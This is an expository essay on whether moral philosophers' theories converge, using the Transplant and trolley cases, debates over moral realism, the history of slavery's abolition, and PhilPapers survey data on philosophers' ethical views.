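# Moral philosophers' persistent disagreement and the claim that their theories converge

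## The question and the theories involved

Moral philosophy is the study of how people ought to act and live. Much of it concerns normative theories, which are general accounts of what makes acts right or wrong. Philosophers have argued over these theories for more than two thousand years, and surveys still find them divided fairly evenly among the main ones. Some philosophers think the theories differ less than they appear to. The best known of them, Derek Parfit (1942–2017), argued that the best versions of several rival theories agree. His claim bears on whether moral problems have a single correct answer that good enough reasoning would find.

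### One patient or five

The theories are easiest to learn by applying them to a case. Philosophers call this one Transplant. Philippa Foot devised an earlier version, and Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave it a form that philosophers still use. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for his yearly check-up. If the surgeon kills him and transplants his organs, all five will live. She asks for his consent, and he refuses. May she operate anyway? Everyone Thomson asked said that she may not. Philosophers usually add that nobody will ever find out and that the surgeon knows this, so the answer cannot depend on the risk of a scandal or lawsuit.

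Consequentialism is the view that rightness depends only on how good the outcomes are. An act consequentialist applies this to single acts: an act is right if no alternative open to the agent would do more good on balance. If the surgeon operates, one person dies and five live, and if she does not, the five die and the one lives. Assuming the six lives are about equally good, operating does more good, so the surgeon is required to operate. The young man's refusal matters only to the extent that it affects the outcome. A utilitarian is a consequentialist who measures outcomes by the sum (or average) of everyone's well-being, counted equally, and an act utilitarian reaches the same verdict by the same calculation.

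Most people find that verdict appalling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes several responses. Some utilitarians accept the verdict and distrust the reaction, arguing that our moral intuitions evolved for normal situations, not ones like this. They can add that real surgeons should never reason this way, because people who try to calculate the best outcome often get it wrong. This view distinguishes what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do.

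Other consequentialists revise their account of what is good. If a killing is worse than five deaths that are not killings, the surgeon should leave the young man alone. But suppose the five are dying because somebody tried to murder them. The world will then contain five killings if she refuses and one if she operates, so operating is again the better choice on this account. A consequentialist can reply that each agent should give extra weight to killings she commits herself. Critics then describe a surgeon who wounded the five patients herself, and the problem returns because she will have killed five people if she refuses and only one if she operates. At each step the consequentialist adjusts the theory to fit a verdict that most people held before they had any theory, which will matter when theories turn out to agree.

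A rule consequentialist judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best outcomes. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* opens with a passage from 1712 in which George Berkeley held a version of this view. He thought we should choose rules for the public good and then act by those rules. The surgeon therefore has to compare rules. One would let doctors take organs without consent whenever they believed this would do the most good. Doctors who accepted it would sometimes misjudge, and patients who knew about it would be afraid to go to hospital. A ban would have better results, so the operation is wrong even on the rare occasion when it would save more lives than it took. This reasoning depends heavily on claims about how doctors and patients behave.

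Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome. Deontologists can still think outcomes matter, as Kamm (2024) points out; they deny only that the greater good always takes priority. The best-known form is Kantian ethics, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. One of Kant's central principles forbids using a person merely as a means. According to *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem* (Kleingeld, 2020), an agent does this if she uses someone to achieve an end of hers and does not, as a matter of moral principle, make that use conditional on his actual consent. The surgeon meets this definition because she goes ahead with using the young man's body to save the five even though he has refused, and she would still meet it if there were more patients to save.

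A bystander sees a runaway trolley heading for five workmen and can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think he may. He has no use for the man on the side track, and would save the five just as well if the track were empty. This seems to explain why the bystander may act when the surgeon may not, but Thomson raised a difficulty with a case in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the one man's body keeps the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs the man there, yet it seems odd that an extra stretch of track should make the switch forbidden. Kleingeld answers that what matters is whether the agent, in his own reasoning, means to use the man, which an outside observer cannot settle by working out which bodies were causally necessary. She does not claim to have justified the ban on using people merely as means, or to have fully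 settled whether the bystander may turn the trolley.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. The agreement is hypothetical, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory, Scanlon requires that the parties be informed and that nobody force them. He discusses Transplant in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. Everyone accepts a general ban on killing, with some exceptions such as self-defence. The five patients could reasonably insist on a further exception, for people whose organs would save others, only if they had a claim on the young man's organs. Granting them that claim would treat human bodies as a common stock that everybody has an equal right to draw on. Scanlon thinks each of us has a special authority over his or her own body and that nobody could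 reasonably reject this idea, though he admits that he has no full defence of it.

A virtue ethicist starts from good character and what a person who has it would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* describes a virtue as a settled disposition that shapes what someone notices, feels and wants as well as what she does. An honest person refrains from cheating because it would be dishonest, not because honesty pays. Virtue ethicists have mostly avoided puzzles like this one, which other philosophers built to test principles. An essay that shares Thomson's title, *The Trolley Problem* (2022), discusses a close relative, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a footbridge into its path. According to the essay, the thought of pushing him would not occur to a virtuous person, who would dismiss it if someone else suggested it. The same presumably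 goes for the surgeon, since a good doctor does not see a man in for a check-up as a source of organs. The essay is less definite about the bystander at the switch, who could turn the trolley or hold back without showing any defect of character.

### Agreement in verdicts and agreement in foundations

Four of these five reasoners forbid the operation, each for a different reason. They agree in verdicts (which acts are right or wrong) but not in foundations (why those acts are right or wrong).

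In easier cases, even the act utilitarian agrees. Hursthouse and Pettigrove (2003), in *Virtue ethics*, give the example of a person who obviously needs help. The utilitarian says to help because this will maximize well-being, the deontologist because a moral rule such as "Do unto others as you would be done by" requires it, and the virtue ethicist because helping would be charitable. People often reach political agreements for different reasons too. The National Catholic Register's *Human Rights and the Truth About Man* recounts that when someone asked the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain how people with such different beliefs had agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, he said they could agree on the rights "provided no one asks us why".

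A moral theory's foundations matter as well as its verdicts, because the reason behind a verdict determines whether it still holds when the facts change. Two theories can therefore agree on every case anyone has met so far and disagree on the next. Suppose doctors never misjudged an outcome, and patients knew the permissive rule and were not bothered by it. The rule consequentialist would then lose both objections to the surgeon's operation, but the Kantian would still object because the young man said no.

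### Moral truth and radical disagreement

Philosophers disagree about which acts are wrong, and also about what kind of disagreement this is. Moral realism holds that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If Jane believes that eating meat is wrong and Eric believes that it is not, a realist would say that one of them is mistaken, just as one would be if they disagreed about the age of the Earth.

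Anti-realism denies this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists several ways of doing so. Nihilists say there are no moral facts. Relativists say that the truth of a moral claim varies with the standards of a person or a society, so Jane and Eric might both be right. Non-cognitivists say that moral convictions are not beliefs but something more like desires or dislikes. On this view, Jane and Eric clash the way two people do when one wants the window open and the other wants it shut. Constructivists, roughly, accept that there are moral truths but say they depend on the outcome of some procedure of reasoning or agreement. An anti-realist can have firm moral opinions, but she doesn't think they answer to a reality independent of us.

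Whether a disagreement threatens realism depends on its source. People who disagree about the death penalty may be disagreeing about whether it deters murder, and better statistics could end the argument. Radical disagreement is moral disagreement that would remain even if all parties were fully informed and reasoned without error. Realists and anti-realists both think this kind is a problem for realism, though they differ over how much of it exists. Transplant is a plausible example. The story fixes the relevant facts, so an act utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about what the surgeon should do cannot be disagreeing about her chances of success. Either could still be making a mistake in reasoning, and neither has a test for this that the other accepts.

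The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a slightly weaker standard, calling a disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the most favourable circumstances that human inquirers could hope for. Idealized reasoning, as philosophers use the term, is the reasoning of a hypothetical agent with full information, unlimited time and no errors, which no human will ever be. The difference may be important, because a disagreement could survive everything people can do to resolve it and still disappear for such an agent.

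### Two opposing inferences

One argument concludes from lasting moral disagreement that moral questions have no single answer, or none that reasoning can reach. The ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. This does not follow, since people have disagreed about plenty of things that have a definite answer. The argument needs a premise connecting truth with agreement, and David Wiggins supplied one when he proposed that if something is true, people will converge on it under favourable circumstances. On this argument, moral philosophers' circumstances are about as favourable as possible, because they have the training and the time and know one another's arguments. Since they still have not converged, either there is nothing for them to converge on or they cannot reach it.

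The opposite argument starts from the claim that moral theories converge and concludes that there is a single answer that better reasoning would find. As Chappell (2021) summarizes in *Parfit's Ethics*, Parfit claims that the best forms of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism ultimately converge. When people start from different premises and reach the same conclusion, a natural explanation is that they have discovered a truth. If that is right, past disagreements reflect the immaturity of the subject. Parfit thought that religion had held moral inquiry back for most of its history and that secular work on it was still young, so it was reasonable to hope for the kind of agreement the sciences have reached.

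The argument from convergence also has gaps. Agreement in verdicts would be weaker evidence than agreement in foundations, for the reason given above. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the theories did not start from separate points. If the defenders of each theory keep amending it until it condemns the surgeon, the theories will agree about her whether or not there is any moral truth about her case. Their agreement may reflect an intuition that all their defenders had from the start.

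### Three questions that people run together

Both arguments conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether there is a moral truth, whether reasoning finds it, and whether all good reasoners reach the same conclusions. An answer to the third does not automatically settle the first two. Yet people who argue from disagreement answer "no" to the third and infer a "no" to one of the others, while people who argue from convergence answer "yes" and infer a "yes" to both.

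There could be a moral truth that no amount of reasoning would reveal. Few realists want to say so, and Russ Shafer-Landau, himself a realist, described the position as coherent but with "about zero appeal". But because it is possible, endless disagreement would not by itself refute realism.

Good reasoners could also all agree even if there were no moral truth. John Mackie, who denied that moral facts exist, argued that moral codes come from ways of life. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Creatures with similar lives and feelings might then settle on similar morals, even after long reflection. An anti-realist can accept everything Parfit says about converging theories and explain the convergence this way.

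There could also be a moral truth that only some good reasoners reach. Two people might start from different convictions, reason flawlessly, and end with consistent views, only one of which is correct. It is debatable whether the person with the correct view discovered the truth or reached it by luck, but the other person has not reached it, and more reasoning of the same kind would not help her. A realist who claims that good reasoners will converge has to explain why their different starting points would stop mattering.

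Knowing a moral truth is also different from being moved by it. A person could know that the surgeon must not operate and feel no inclination to stop her. According to Chappell, Parfit thought that someone who fails to care about what really matters is making a real mistake, much like someone who ignores evidence, but a well-informed person can make this mistake.

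## The historical record of moral disagreement and agreement

The arguments from lasting disagreement and from convergence both depend on historical examples. Philosophers have pursued many moral disputes for centuries without resolving them, but many other disputes have ended.

### Disputes that are still open

Philosophers still disagree about how much more we may care about our own families than about strangers, which is one of the oldest moral disagreements. In China in the fifth century BC, Mozi argued for impartial care, meaning that people should care about other people's families and states as they do about their own. The *Mozi*, the book named after him, describes a man leaving on a dangerous journey who must entrust his parents, wife and children to one of two friends. One cares about everybody impartially and the other favours his own. According to the book, even people who reject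 impartial care would choose the impartial friend. Confucians held that love should be graded, strongest for one's parents and weaker with distance. Mencius, the leading Confucian of the next century, complained that caring for everyone equally amounts to having no father. In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin asked whether to rescue Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid from a fire. He chose Fénelon, because his books would benefit thousands, and said he should do so even if the chambermaid were his mother.

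Kant's followers and Jeremy Bentham's have been arguing since the 1780s, when Bentham first set out utilitarianism systematically. They disagree about punishment, for example. Bentham thought all punishment is bad in itself and justified only if it prevents something worse. Kant thought criminals must get what they deserve whether or not it does any good. He wrote that if the people of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison. Philosophers still defend both positions.

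Sextus Empiricus, writing around 200 AD, systematically used disagreements like these. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* he contrasted customs, reporting for instance that Persians married their mothers and Egyptians their sisters, while his own people forbade both. He did the same with philosophers' theories of the good. He advised suspending judgment about whether anything is good or bad by nature, and living by ordinary custom. The customs are fairly weak evidence, because most Persians and Greeks had never tried to resolve the matter by argument.

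Brian Leiter's version avoids this weakness. In *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement*, a 2010 essay for the National Humanities Center, he sets folk morality aside and looks only at philosophers, who know one another's arguments. He says we don't find lifelong Kantians converting to Bentham's utilitarianism, even gradually, or lifelong Benthamites converting to Kantianism. Each school makes progress by its own standards (most utilitarians think John Stuart Mill improved on Bentham), but its members increasingly talk only to each other. Utilitarians have become good at explaining how they can agree with Kantians about particular cases, but Kantians mostly remain unpersuaded. Leiter takes this as evidence that there are no moral facts, whereas Parfit would have pointed out that secular ethics is young.

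Leiter does not count conversions, and somebody who looked would probably find a few. But the dispute could end without committed Kantians converting. Scientists can be stubborn too, and a field can still settle a question if students stop joining the losing side. It is more telling that this hasn't happened in moral philosophy, where both schools still attract new members after two hundred years.

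Ralph Wedgwood replied that moral philosophers agree about far more than Leiter suggests. They all accept that we should normally keep our promises, refrain from lying, killing and torture, and help people in need. He thought runaway trolleys were almost the only concrete cases that divided the theories. He exaggerated, since philosophers also disagree about abortion, eating meat and how much rich people should give away. But he is right that the most stubborn disputes are about foundations.

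### Slavery

Slavery is the standard example of a moral question that people have settled. Aristotle described the just acquisition of slaves as a kind of hunting or war, and under Exodus, a master goes unpunished if the slave he has beaten gets up after a day or two. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, quotes both passages and comments that anyone who wrote them today would have to be insane. Aristotle also mentioned people who thought slavery contrary to nature, so the objection is at least as old as his defence, but it had little effect for about two thousand years.

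Moves against slavery then came quickly. In 1772 Lord Mansfield, England's chief justice, freed James Somerset, ruling that English law did not support holding him. The historian Orville Vernon Burton notes that much of the public wrongly concluded that Mansfield had abolished slavery, though it continued to flourish in the West Indies. According to The New York Review of Books, Philadelphia Quakers led the founding of the world's first antislavery society in 1775, and Vermont outlawed slavery in its constitution two years later. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to allow slavery, ended it in 1888, and slavery is now illegal everywhere.

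Moral argument clearly played a part in this, but it did not always bring the two sides closer together, and in the United States it took a war to end slavery. According to EBSCO (2023), Southern apologists for slavery went from defending it to aggressively arguing its virtues in the early 1830s, and these arguments strengthened the bonds among Southerners.

The agreement that followed was also only about the verdict that slavery is wrong. Kantians and utilitarians could both accept that verdict without giving up their theories, so it did not resolve the dispute between them.

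### The arguments from past agreement

Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (2019) quotes an argument from Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith argues that people once disagreed about slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy as deeply as they now disagree about other things, and that moral argument helped to end those disagreements. Since moral argument tends to produce agreement, he concludes, we have reason to expect that the desires of fully rational people would converge. (Smith writes about desires because he thinks, roughly, that the right act is the one we would want done if we were fully rational.) He says the best explanation of this tendency is that people are converging on moral truths that are extremely unobvious but can be worked out by reasoning.

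How strong the tendency toward agreement looks depends heavily on which disputes we count. Smith's examples are practical questions on which people came to agree. If we add the disputes over impartial care and the purpose of punishment, the tendency looks much weaker. Smith was aware of entrenched disagreements and thought that we can often explain them in ways that make them less threatening, for instance by pointing to bad reasoning. But then much of the support that the induction was supposed to provide has to come from these explanations.

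Huemer uses a much larger body of evidence to argue that humanity has been moving towards liberalism for millennia, and faster in the last two centuries. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that recognizes people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Governments have given up judicial torture, women have gained the vote, and the British and French empires have collapsed.

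Huemer thinks that rival explanations leave too much to coincidence. He argues that biological evolution is too slow to explain the changes, since American racism did not decline in the 1960s because racists started having fewer children. Lincoln's need to win the Civil War may explain American emancipation, but it does not explain why every other country abolished slavery too. Even if slavery ended because it suited farming economies better than industrial ones, we would still need separate explanations for women's suffrage, the decline of torture and the loss of enthusiasm for war, which all moved in the same direction at about the same time.

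Huemer's own explanation is that liberalism is correct. He argues that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time and that slavery is seriously unjust, so people were likely to come to see it as seriously unjust. People also tend to abolish practices they consider seriously unjust, so they were likely to abolish slavery. Huemer claims that slavery's injustice, combined with these two generalizations about people, makes abolition predictable, not that injustice physically causes anything.

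Huemer describes a mechanism by which moral beliefs could become more accurate. In any society, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and later reformers who took his position for granted could go further. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they are on average more rational than their opponents and more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders. This mechanism requires no great insight from any individual, but it assumes that the reformers were slightly better at seeing the moral truth, which is the point in dispute.

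### What else could explain the agreement

We judge past values by our own. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill point out that the same process shaped both modern Western values and us, so it is hardly surprising that we like those values. It is also trivially true that past values changed into present ones. Huemer partly answers this by defining liberalism by its content, so that even someone who despised equality could accept that the world has moved towards it. But that person would consider the trend a decline, and the trend alone would give them no reason to think otherwise.

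Huemer has an argument that might persuade her. Evolution and culture would lead us to expect people to favour their own group, and liberalism goes against that tendency, so it looks more like overcoming a bias than like another bias. But he also says that the belief that one's own children matter more than other people appears to be an evolutionary bias. Mencius would not have accepted that, and it isn't clear that he should have.

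The direction of the trend may depend on when one looks. A character in Slate Star Codex's dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) objects that the West spent about five hundred years colonizing before it spent fifty decolonizing, and asks what Huemer would have concluded in 1750. Changes for the worse are also easy to overlook. Huemer says it is difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the huge rise in incarceration, and factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now kills over 70 billion land animals a year. A utilitarian who goes by total well-being might regret smaller families, since the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. Although some of these are changes in practice more than in attitude, and Huemer's liberalism is a view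 about persons, they still make the record look less like steady progress.

Even where opinions really have converged, the causes may have had little to do with good reasoning. Hassan calls such causes arational. Speakers can win arguments through rhetoric or good looks, and listeners may be afraid to stand out. He cites an experiment from the 1930s by Muzafer Sherif, who showed people a spot of light in a dark room and asked how it moved. Their answers varied widely when they were alone but converged in a group, even though the light was stationary.

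Power has also often produced moral agreement. Non-Muslims under early Islamic rule paid a special tax that they could avoid by converting, and Hassan suggests that later generations came to hold sincerely the beliefs their ancestors had adopted for advantage. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the more recent example of the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy until the federal government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president received a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement against slavery also arose partly in this way, because many countries gave it up under pressure from Britain.

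This weakens Huemer's appeal to coincidence. Similar changes in fifty countries are surprising only if the countries changed independently, and Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that they did not. Societies copied, pressured and negotiated with one another, and reform movements overlapped. Opponents of slavery were often opposing racism, for example, and campaigners for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights. The convergence to be explained is therefore closer to one large event than to dozens of separate discoveries. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this event might easily have turned out differently. Modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialized first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War.

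Economic change is probably the most popular rival explanation. Robin Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress* that rising wealth fits the data on values much better than gradual moral learning does. He also doubts that opinions vary less now than they did thousands of years ago. But the crude economic explanation doesn't fit slavery well, because New World slavery was profitable. The historian Seymour Drescher, cited in The New York Review of Books, called Britain's abolition of its slave trade "econocide". Hopster offers a better version, in which people had disputed the morality of slavery long before abolitionism gained momentum, and the campaign succeeded once wage labour offered a workable alternative. On this account, slavery could still have been profitable when people first became able to imagine doing without it.

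Hopster also allows that reasoning can change moral views. People dislike being inconsistent, so someone who accepts rights for one group has to find a relevant difference before denying them to another. An anti-realist can give this explanation without mentioning moral truth. But as Hopster admits, consistency does not determine the direction of change, since a person can also restore it by denying rights to both groups.

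The philosopher Shaun Nichols warned against explaining a broad trend with many separate stories, because that would make the trend an accident. Hassan replies that unified alternatives exist, such as Nietzsche's theory that the weak promoted equality out of resentment and to protect themselves from the strong. He does not defend Nietzsche's theory and thinks the possibility of such explanations is enough. That seems insufficient, because Huemer claims only to have the best explanation, and a rival has to be at least as good. Hopster's causes are stronger rivals because historians can document them. But a realist can accept most of them too, and the historical record would look much the same whether or not people were discovering moral truths. Perhaps wage labour removed the motive for making excuses, and people then saw what had been true all along.

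According to David Sobel, whom Hassan quotes, Smith's argument needs evidence that facts, logic and reason changed people's moral views more than force and guile did. Historians could supply some of this evidence. British abolitionists circulated a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed how tightly traders packed people into the hold, and anyone who turned against the trade after seeing it was responding to a fact. With enough cases like this, we could conclude that information and argument changed people's minds and that the change lasted, but not that a moral truth was responsible. An anti-realist would also expect people who dislike suffering to object once they learn how much of it there is.

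Hassan limits his criticism to ordinary moral opinion. He also doubts that agreement among moral philosophers would support realism, but admits that his arguments do not obviously apply to such agreement. No one has used conquest or taxes to make philosophers accept utilitarianism, although they presumably feel some pressure to agree with their teachers and colleagues.

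## Surveys of what moral philosophers believe

Leiter described moral philosophers as rival schools that seldom persuade each other, and Wedgwood replied that they agree about most of what people should do. Surveys make it possible to check both claims for philosophers working today.

### Division over theory

Bourget and Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey in October and November 2020 and reported the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They invited 7,685 professional philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Those invited either held regular posts in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK or the US, or worked elsewhere and published in English. Everyone answered 40 main questions and at least ten of 60 others. Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, and the figures here count both. Most respondents were not moral philosophers, since only 358 listed normative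 ethics among their specialities.

One of the main questions offered a choice of deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics.

| Theory | Inclusive | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

The inclusive figure includes everyone who endorsed a theory, while the exclusive figure includes only those who endorsed no other. Someone who accepts both deontology and virtue ethics therefore appears in two rows of the inclusive column and in none of the exclusive column.

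Virtue ethics comes first whether or not people who endorsed more than one theory are counted, but deontology is ahead of consequentialism only when they are. About 39% of the people who endorsed deontology also endorsed another theory, compared with 32% for virtue ethics and 30% for consequentialism. This may be because a deontologist can give weight to outcomes, whereas a strict consequentialist cannot give independent weight to anything else.

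Only about two-thirds of respondents chose exactly one of the three theories. About 15% combined them, and others were undecided or wrote in their own view. Among the write-in answers, 31 were for pluralism, roughly the view that there are several basic moral considerations and none underlies the rest. Another 23 were for particularism, which is skepticism that general principles can capture what makes acts right. Bourget and Chalmers point out that a pluralist could tick several theories or write in an alternative, so the number of combined answers understates how many people hold mixed views.

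The three options are also rather crude. Act and rule consequentialists share a label although they disagree about the surgeon, and contractualists have no label of their own. A philosopher who accepted Parfit's claim of convergence would have had trouble answering. She might have chosen both deontology and consequentialism, but so might someone who thought each theory was partly right.

Specialists are divided too, though they lean more towards deontology than other philosophers do. Among people who endorsed at least one of the theories, 48.7% of specialists in normative ethics endorsed deontology, compared with 37.2% of everyone else. These percentages are higher than those in the table because they leave out people who gave some other answer. Bourget and Chalmers list no statistically significant difference between specialists and other philosophers on consequentialism or virtue ethics.

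Philosophers may specialize in a subject because of what they already believe, so specialists' opinions do not necessarily deserve more weight, even though specialists know the arguments best. The survey's most extreme example is philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists are theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Most of those 78% probably did not become theists by studying the arguments for God's existence. Bourget and Chalmers say they cannot tell from their data whether studying a subject changed people's views or their views led them to study it, or whether specialists are more likely to be right.

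Most respondents think there is moral truth despite their division over theories, with 62.1% accepting or leaning towards moral realism and 26.1% towards anti-realism. Respondents may simply be used to disagreement, since the same survey found them split over quantum mechanics and the foundations of mathematics.

### Verdicts on cases

Philosophers agree more about some particular acts than about theories.

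| Question | More common answer | Less common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley, killing one to save five? | Turn it: 63.4% | Don't: 13.3% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to save five? | Don't push: 56.0% | Push: 22.0% |
| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible: 81.7% | Impermissible: 13.1% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible: 75.1% | Permissible: 17.7% |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible: 64.2% | Impermissible: 19.5% |
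| Eating meat in ordinary circumstances | Permissible: 48.0% | Impermissible: 44.9% |

Many respondents did not choose either option on the trolley questions. On the original version, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 5.1% thought the question was too unclear to answer, 6.2% thought there was no fact of the matter, and 7.7% were undecided. Among those who chose one of the two options, 83% would turn the trolley and 72% would refuse to push the man. Specialists in normative ethics agree slightly more, at 88% and 76%.

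Most philosophers judge the two cases differently, even though one person dies and five live in both. An act utilitarian who takes the stories at face value should give the same answer to both. Still, a sizeable minority of philosophers, 22%, would push.

Philosophers are almost evenly divided on eating meat, and ethicists are only slightly more opposed to it than other philosophers. Among specialists in normative ethics, 48.7% thought eating meat impermissible. Bourget and Chalmers cite earlier work by Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues that found a larger gap: 60% of ethicists rated it negatively, compared with 45% of other philosophers. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects on eight moral issues, including vegetarianism and giving to charity. The ethicists expressed somewhat stricter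 attitudes on some of these issues.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Just over half (53.2%) favour objective list theories, on which some things, such as knowledge or friendship, can be good for you whether or not you want or enjoy them. Another 18.6% think well-being consists in getting what you want, and 12.7% think it consists in pleasure or other experiences. This disagreement matters especially for utilitarians, who can agree that we should maximize total well-being but disagree about what it consists in.

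### How far theory predicts verdicts

If philosophers worked out their verdicts from their theories, we could learn a lot about someone's verdicts from her theory. Bourget and Chalmers measured how answers were related using correlations, which run from −1 to 1. At 0, the answers to two questions have no linear relationship, and at 1 or −1 each answer predicts the other perfectly.

Endorsing consequentialism has a correlation of 0.42 with being willing to push the man off the footbridge. The connection is real but loose, since attitudes to consequentialism account for about 18% (0.42 squared) of the variation in answers about the footbridge.

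The totals also show how loosely people's theories match their verdicts on cases. Consequentialism was endorsed by 532 people, but only 382 would push, so at least 150 consequentialists did not choose to push. Some of them are probably rule consequentialists, who can object to pushing for the same reasons that they object to the surgeon's operation. Meanwhile, 1,101 people would turn the trolley, and at least 569 of them, more than half, did not endorse consequentialism, the theory that most obviously recommends turning it.

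Bourget and Chalmers list the survey's strongest correlations, down to about 0.35. The footbridge case is the only concrete moral question on the list that correlates with a normative theory. Views about abortion correlate with religious belief instead (−0.65 between theism and thinking abortion permissible). Veganism correlates with youth, though more weakly (0.27).

Normative theories correlate more strongly with other theoretical views. Deontology, for instance, has a correlation of 0.50 with a Kantian account of practical reason (what it is to have reasons to act). But even across the whole survey, philosophers' answers to some questions only weakly predict their answers to others. Ten answers, which Bourget and Chalmers chose for their power to predict the others, together explained only 11.9% of the variation.

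The link between theories and verdicts may be weak because the survey's labels are too broad. If it had separated act from rule consequentialists, theory would surely have predicted answers about the footbridge better. The link may also be weak because many philosophers reach their verdicts first and then look for a theory that fits them, like the consequentialists who revised their account of the good to avoid concluding that the surgeon should kill the patient. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but we cannot tell from correlations how much each contributes.

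The order of the questions also affected the answers. Among people who refused to push the man, 32.9% also refused to turn the trolley if they saw the footbridge question first, compared with 16.5% if they saw it second. Perhaps people who had just refused to kill one man to save five did not want to contradict themselves. Such order effects seem to be unusual, though. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of questions, including the footbridge and normative theory, and found no significant effect of order after correcting for the number of tests.

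### Change since 2009

Bourget and Chalmers had run a smaller survey in 2009. The answers of philosophers who took both surveys show how opinion changed within the same group.

| Theory | 2009 | 2020 | Change in points | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% | −5.7 | −4.0 |
| Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% | +2.7 | +4.4 |

These figures count only people who endorsed a single theory because, as PhilPapers explains, the 2009 survey gave people few ways to endorse a combination. The share of people who gave some other answer or skipped the question rose from 31.8% to 36.8%, so support for the three theories fell by an average of about 1.7 points. The swing corrects for this by comparing each theory's change with the average change. Consequentialism fell by 5.7 points, 4.0 more than the average, and virtue ethics did 4.4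 points better than average.

Those swings were among the largest in the survey. Most swings were under 2 points, which Bourget and Chalmers think tends to confirm the common impression that philosophers do not often change their minds. That would not surprise Leiter. But a swing is a net figure, so it would be zero if ten Kantians became utilitarians and ten utilitarians became Kantians. The survey does not show how many people converted, only that conversions did not add up to a large movement towards one theory.

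The group became more evenly divided between 2009 and 2020, as the gap between the most and least popular theories fell from 13.4 points to 5.0. The largest swing was on the trolley problem, one of the few cases where philosophers had a clear majority view. The share who would turn the trolley fell from 74.8% to 67.4%, and the share who would not rose from 6.2% to 10.7%.

This may be partly due to who chose to answer twice. Bourget and Chalmers also compared all respondents from a set of leading departments in 2009 with all respondents from a similar set in 2020, and the swings on normative theory were all below 2 points. Neither comparison shows philosophers converging on a theory, though eleven years is a short time in a dispute that has lasted since the 1780s.

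### Ethicists on practical questions

Two other surveys asked ethicists about a much longer list of around a hundred practical issues. The first recruited mainly from readers of two philosophy blogs and used answers from 364 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, most of whom claimed some expertise in ethics. To get a less self-selected group, the second contacted 136 ethicists at randomly chosen American universities and colleges, and 48 replied.

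In the first survey, participants were divided almost evenly over normative theory. In the second, virtue ethics did somewhat better, with 42.5% accepting or leaning towards it, but participants were still divided. Participants in the first survey were also fairly evenly split over what justifies punishment, the question on which Kant and Bentham disagreed, but 85% of those with some expertise on punishment thought that capital punishment should be illegal.

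Large majorities agreed on many other practical questions. In the second survey, 98% thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage. Every participant condemned slavery, dangerous child labour, and imprisoning or killing people for their religious beliefs. More than 97% condemned foot binding and the use of torture as punishment. Participants were divided over some issues, such as whether to keep animals in zoos, whether to bring back extinct species, and whether employers may give preference to applicants because of their race or gender.

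These results support Wedgwood, but the amount of agreement depends on which questions a survey asks. If it includes slavery and foot binding, ethicists will look united. The answers on abortion are more informative. Among participants in the first survey who had an opinion, 91% thought abortion should be legal in the first trimester, 82.5% in the second, and only 51% in the third. Late in pregnancy the foetus is more developed, so its claims are harder to dismiss, but the woman still has a strong claim to decide what happens to her body. A large majority can disappear when the considerations that different theories emphasize conflict strongly.

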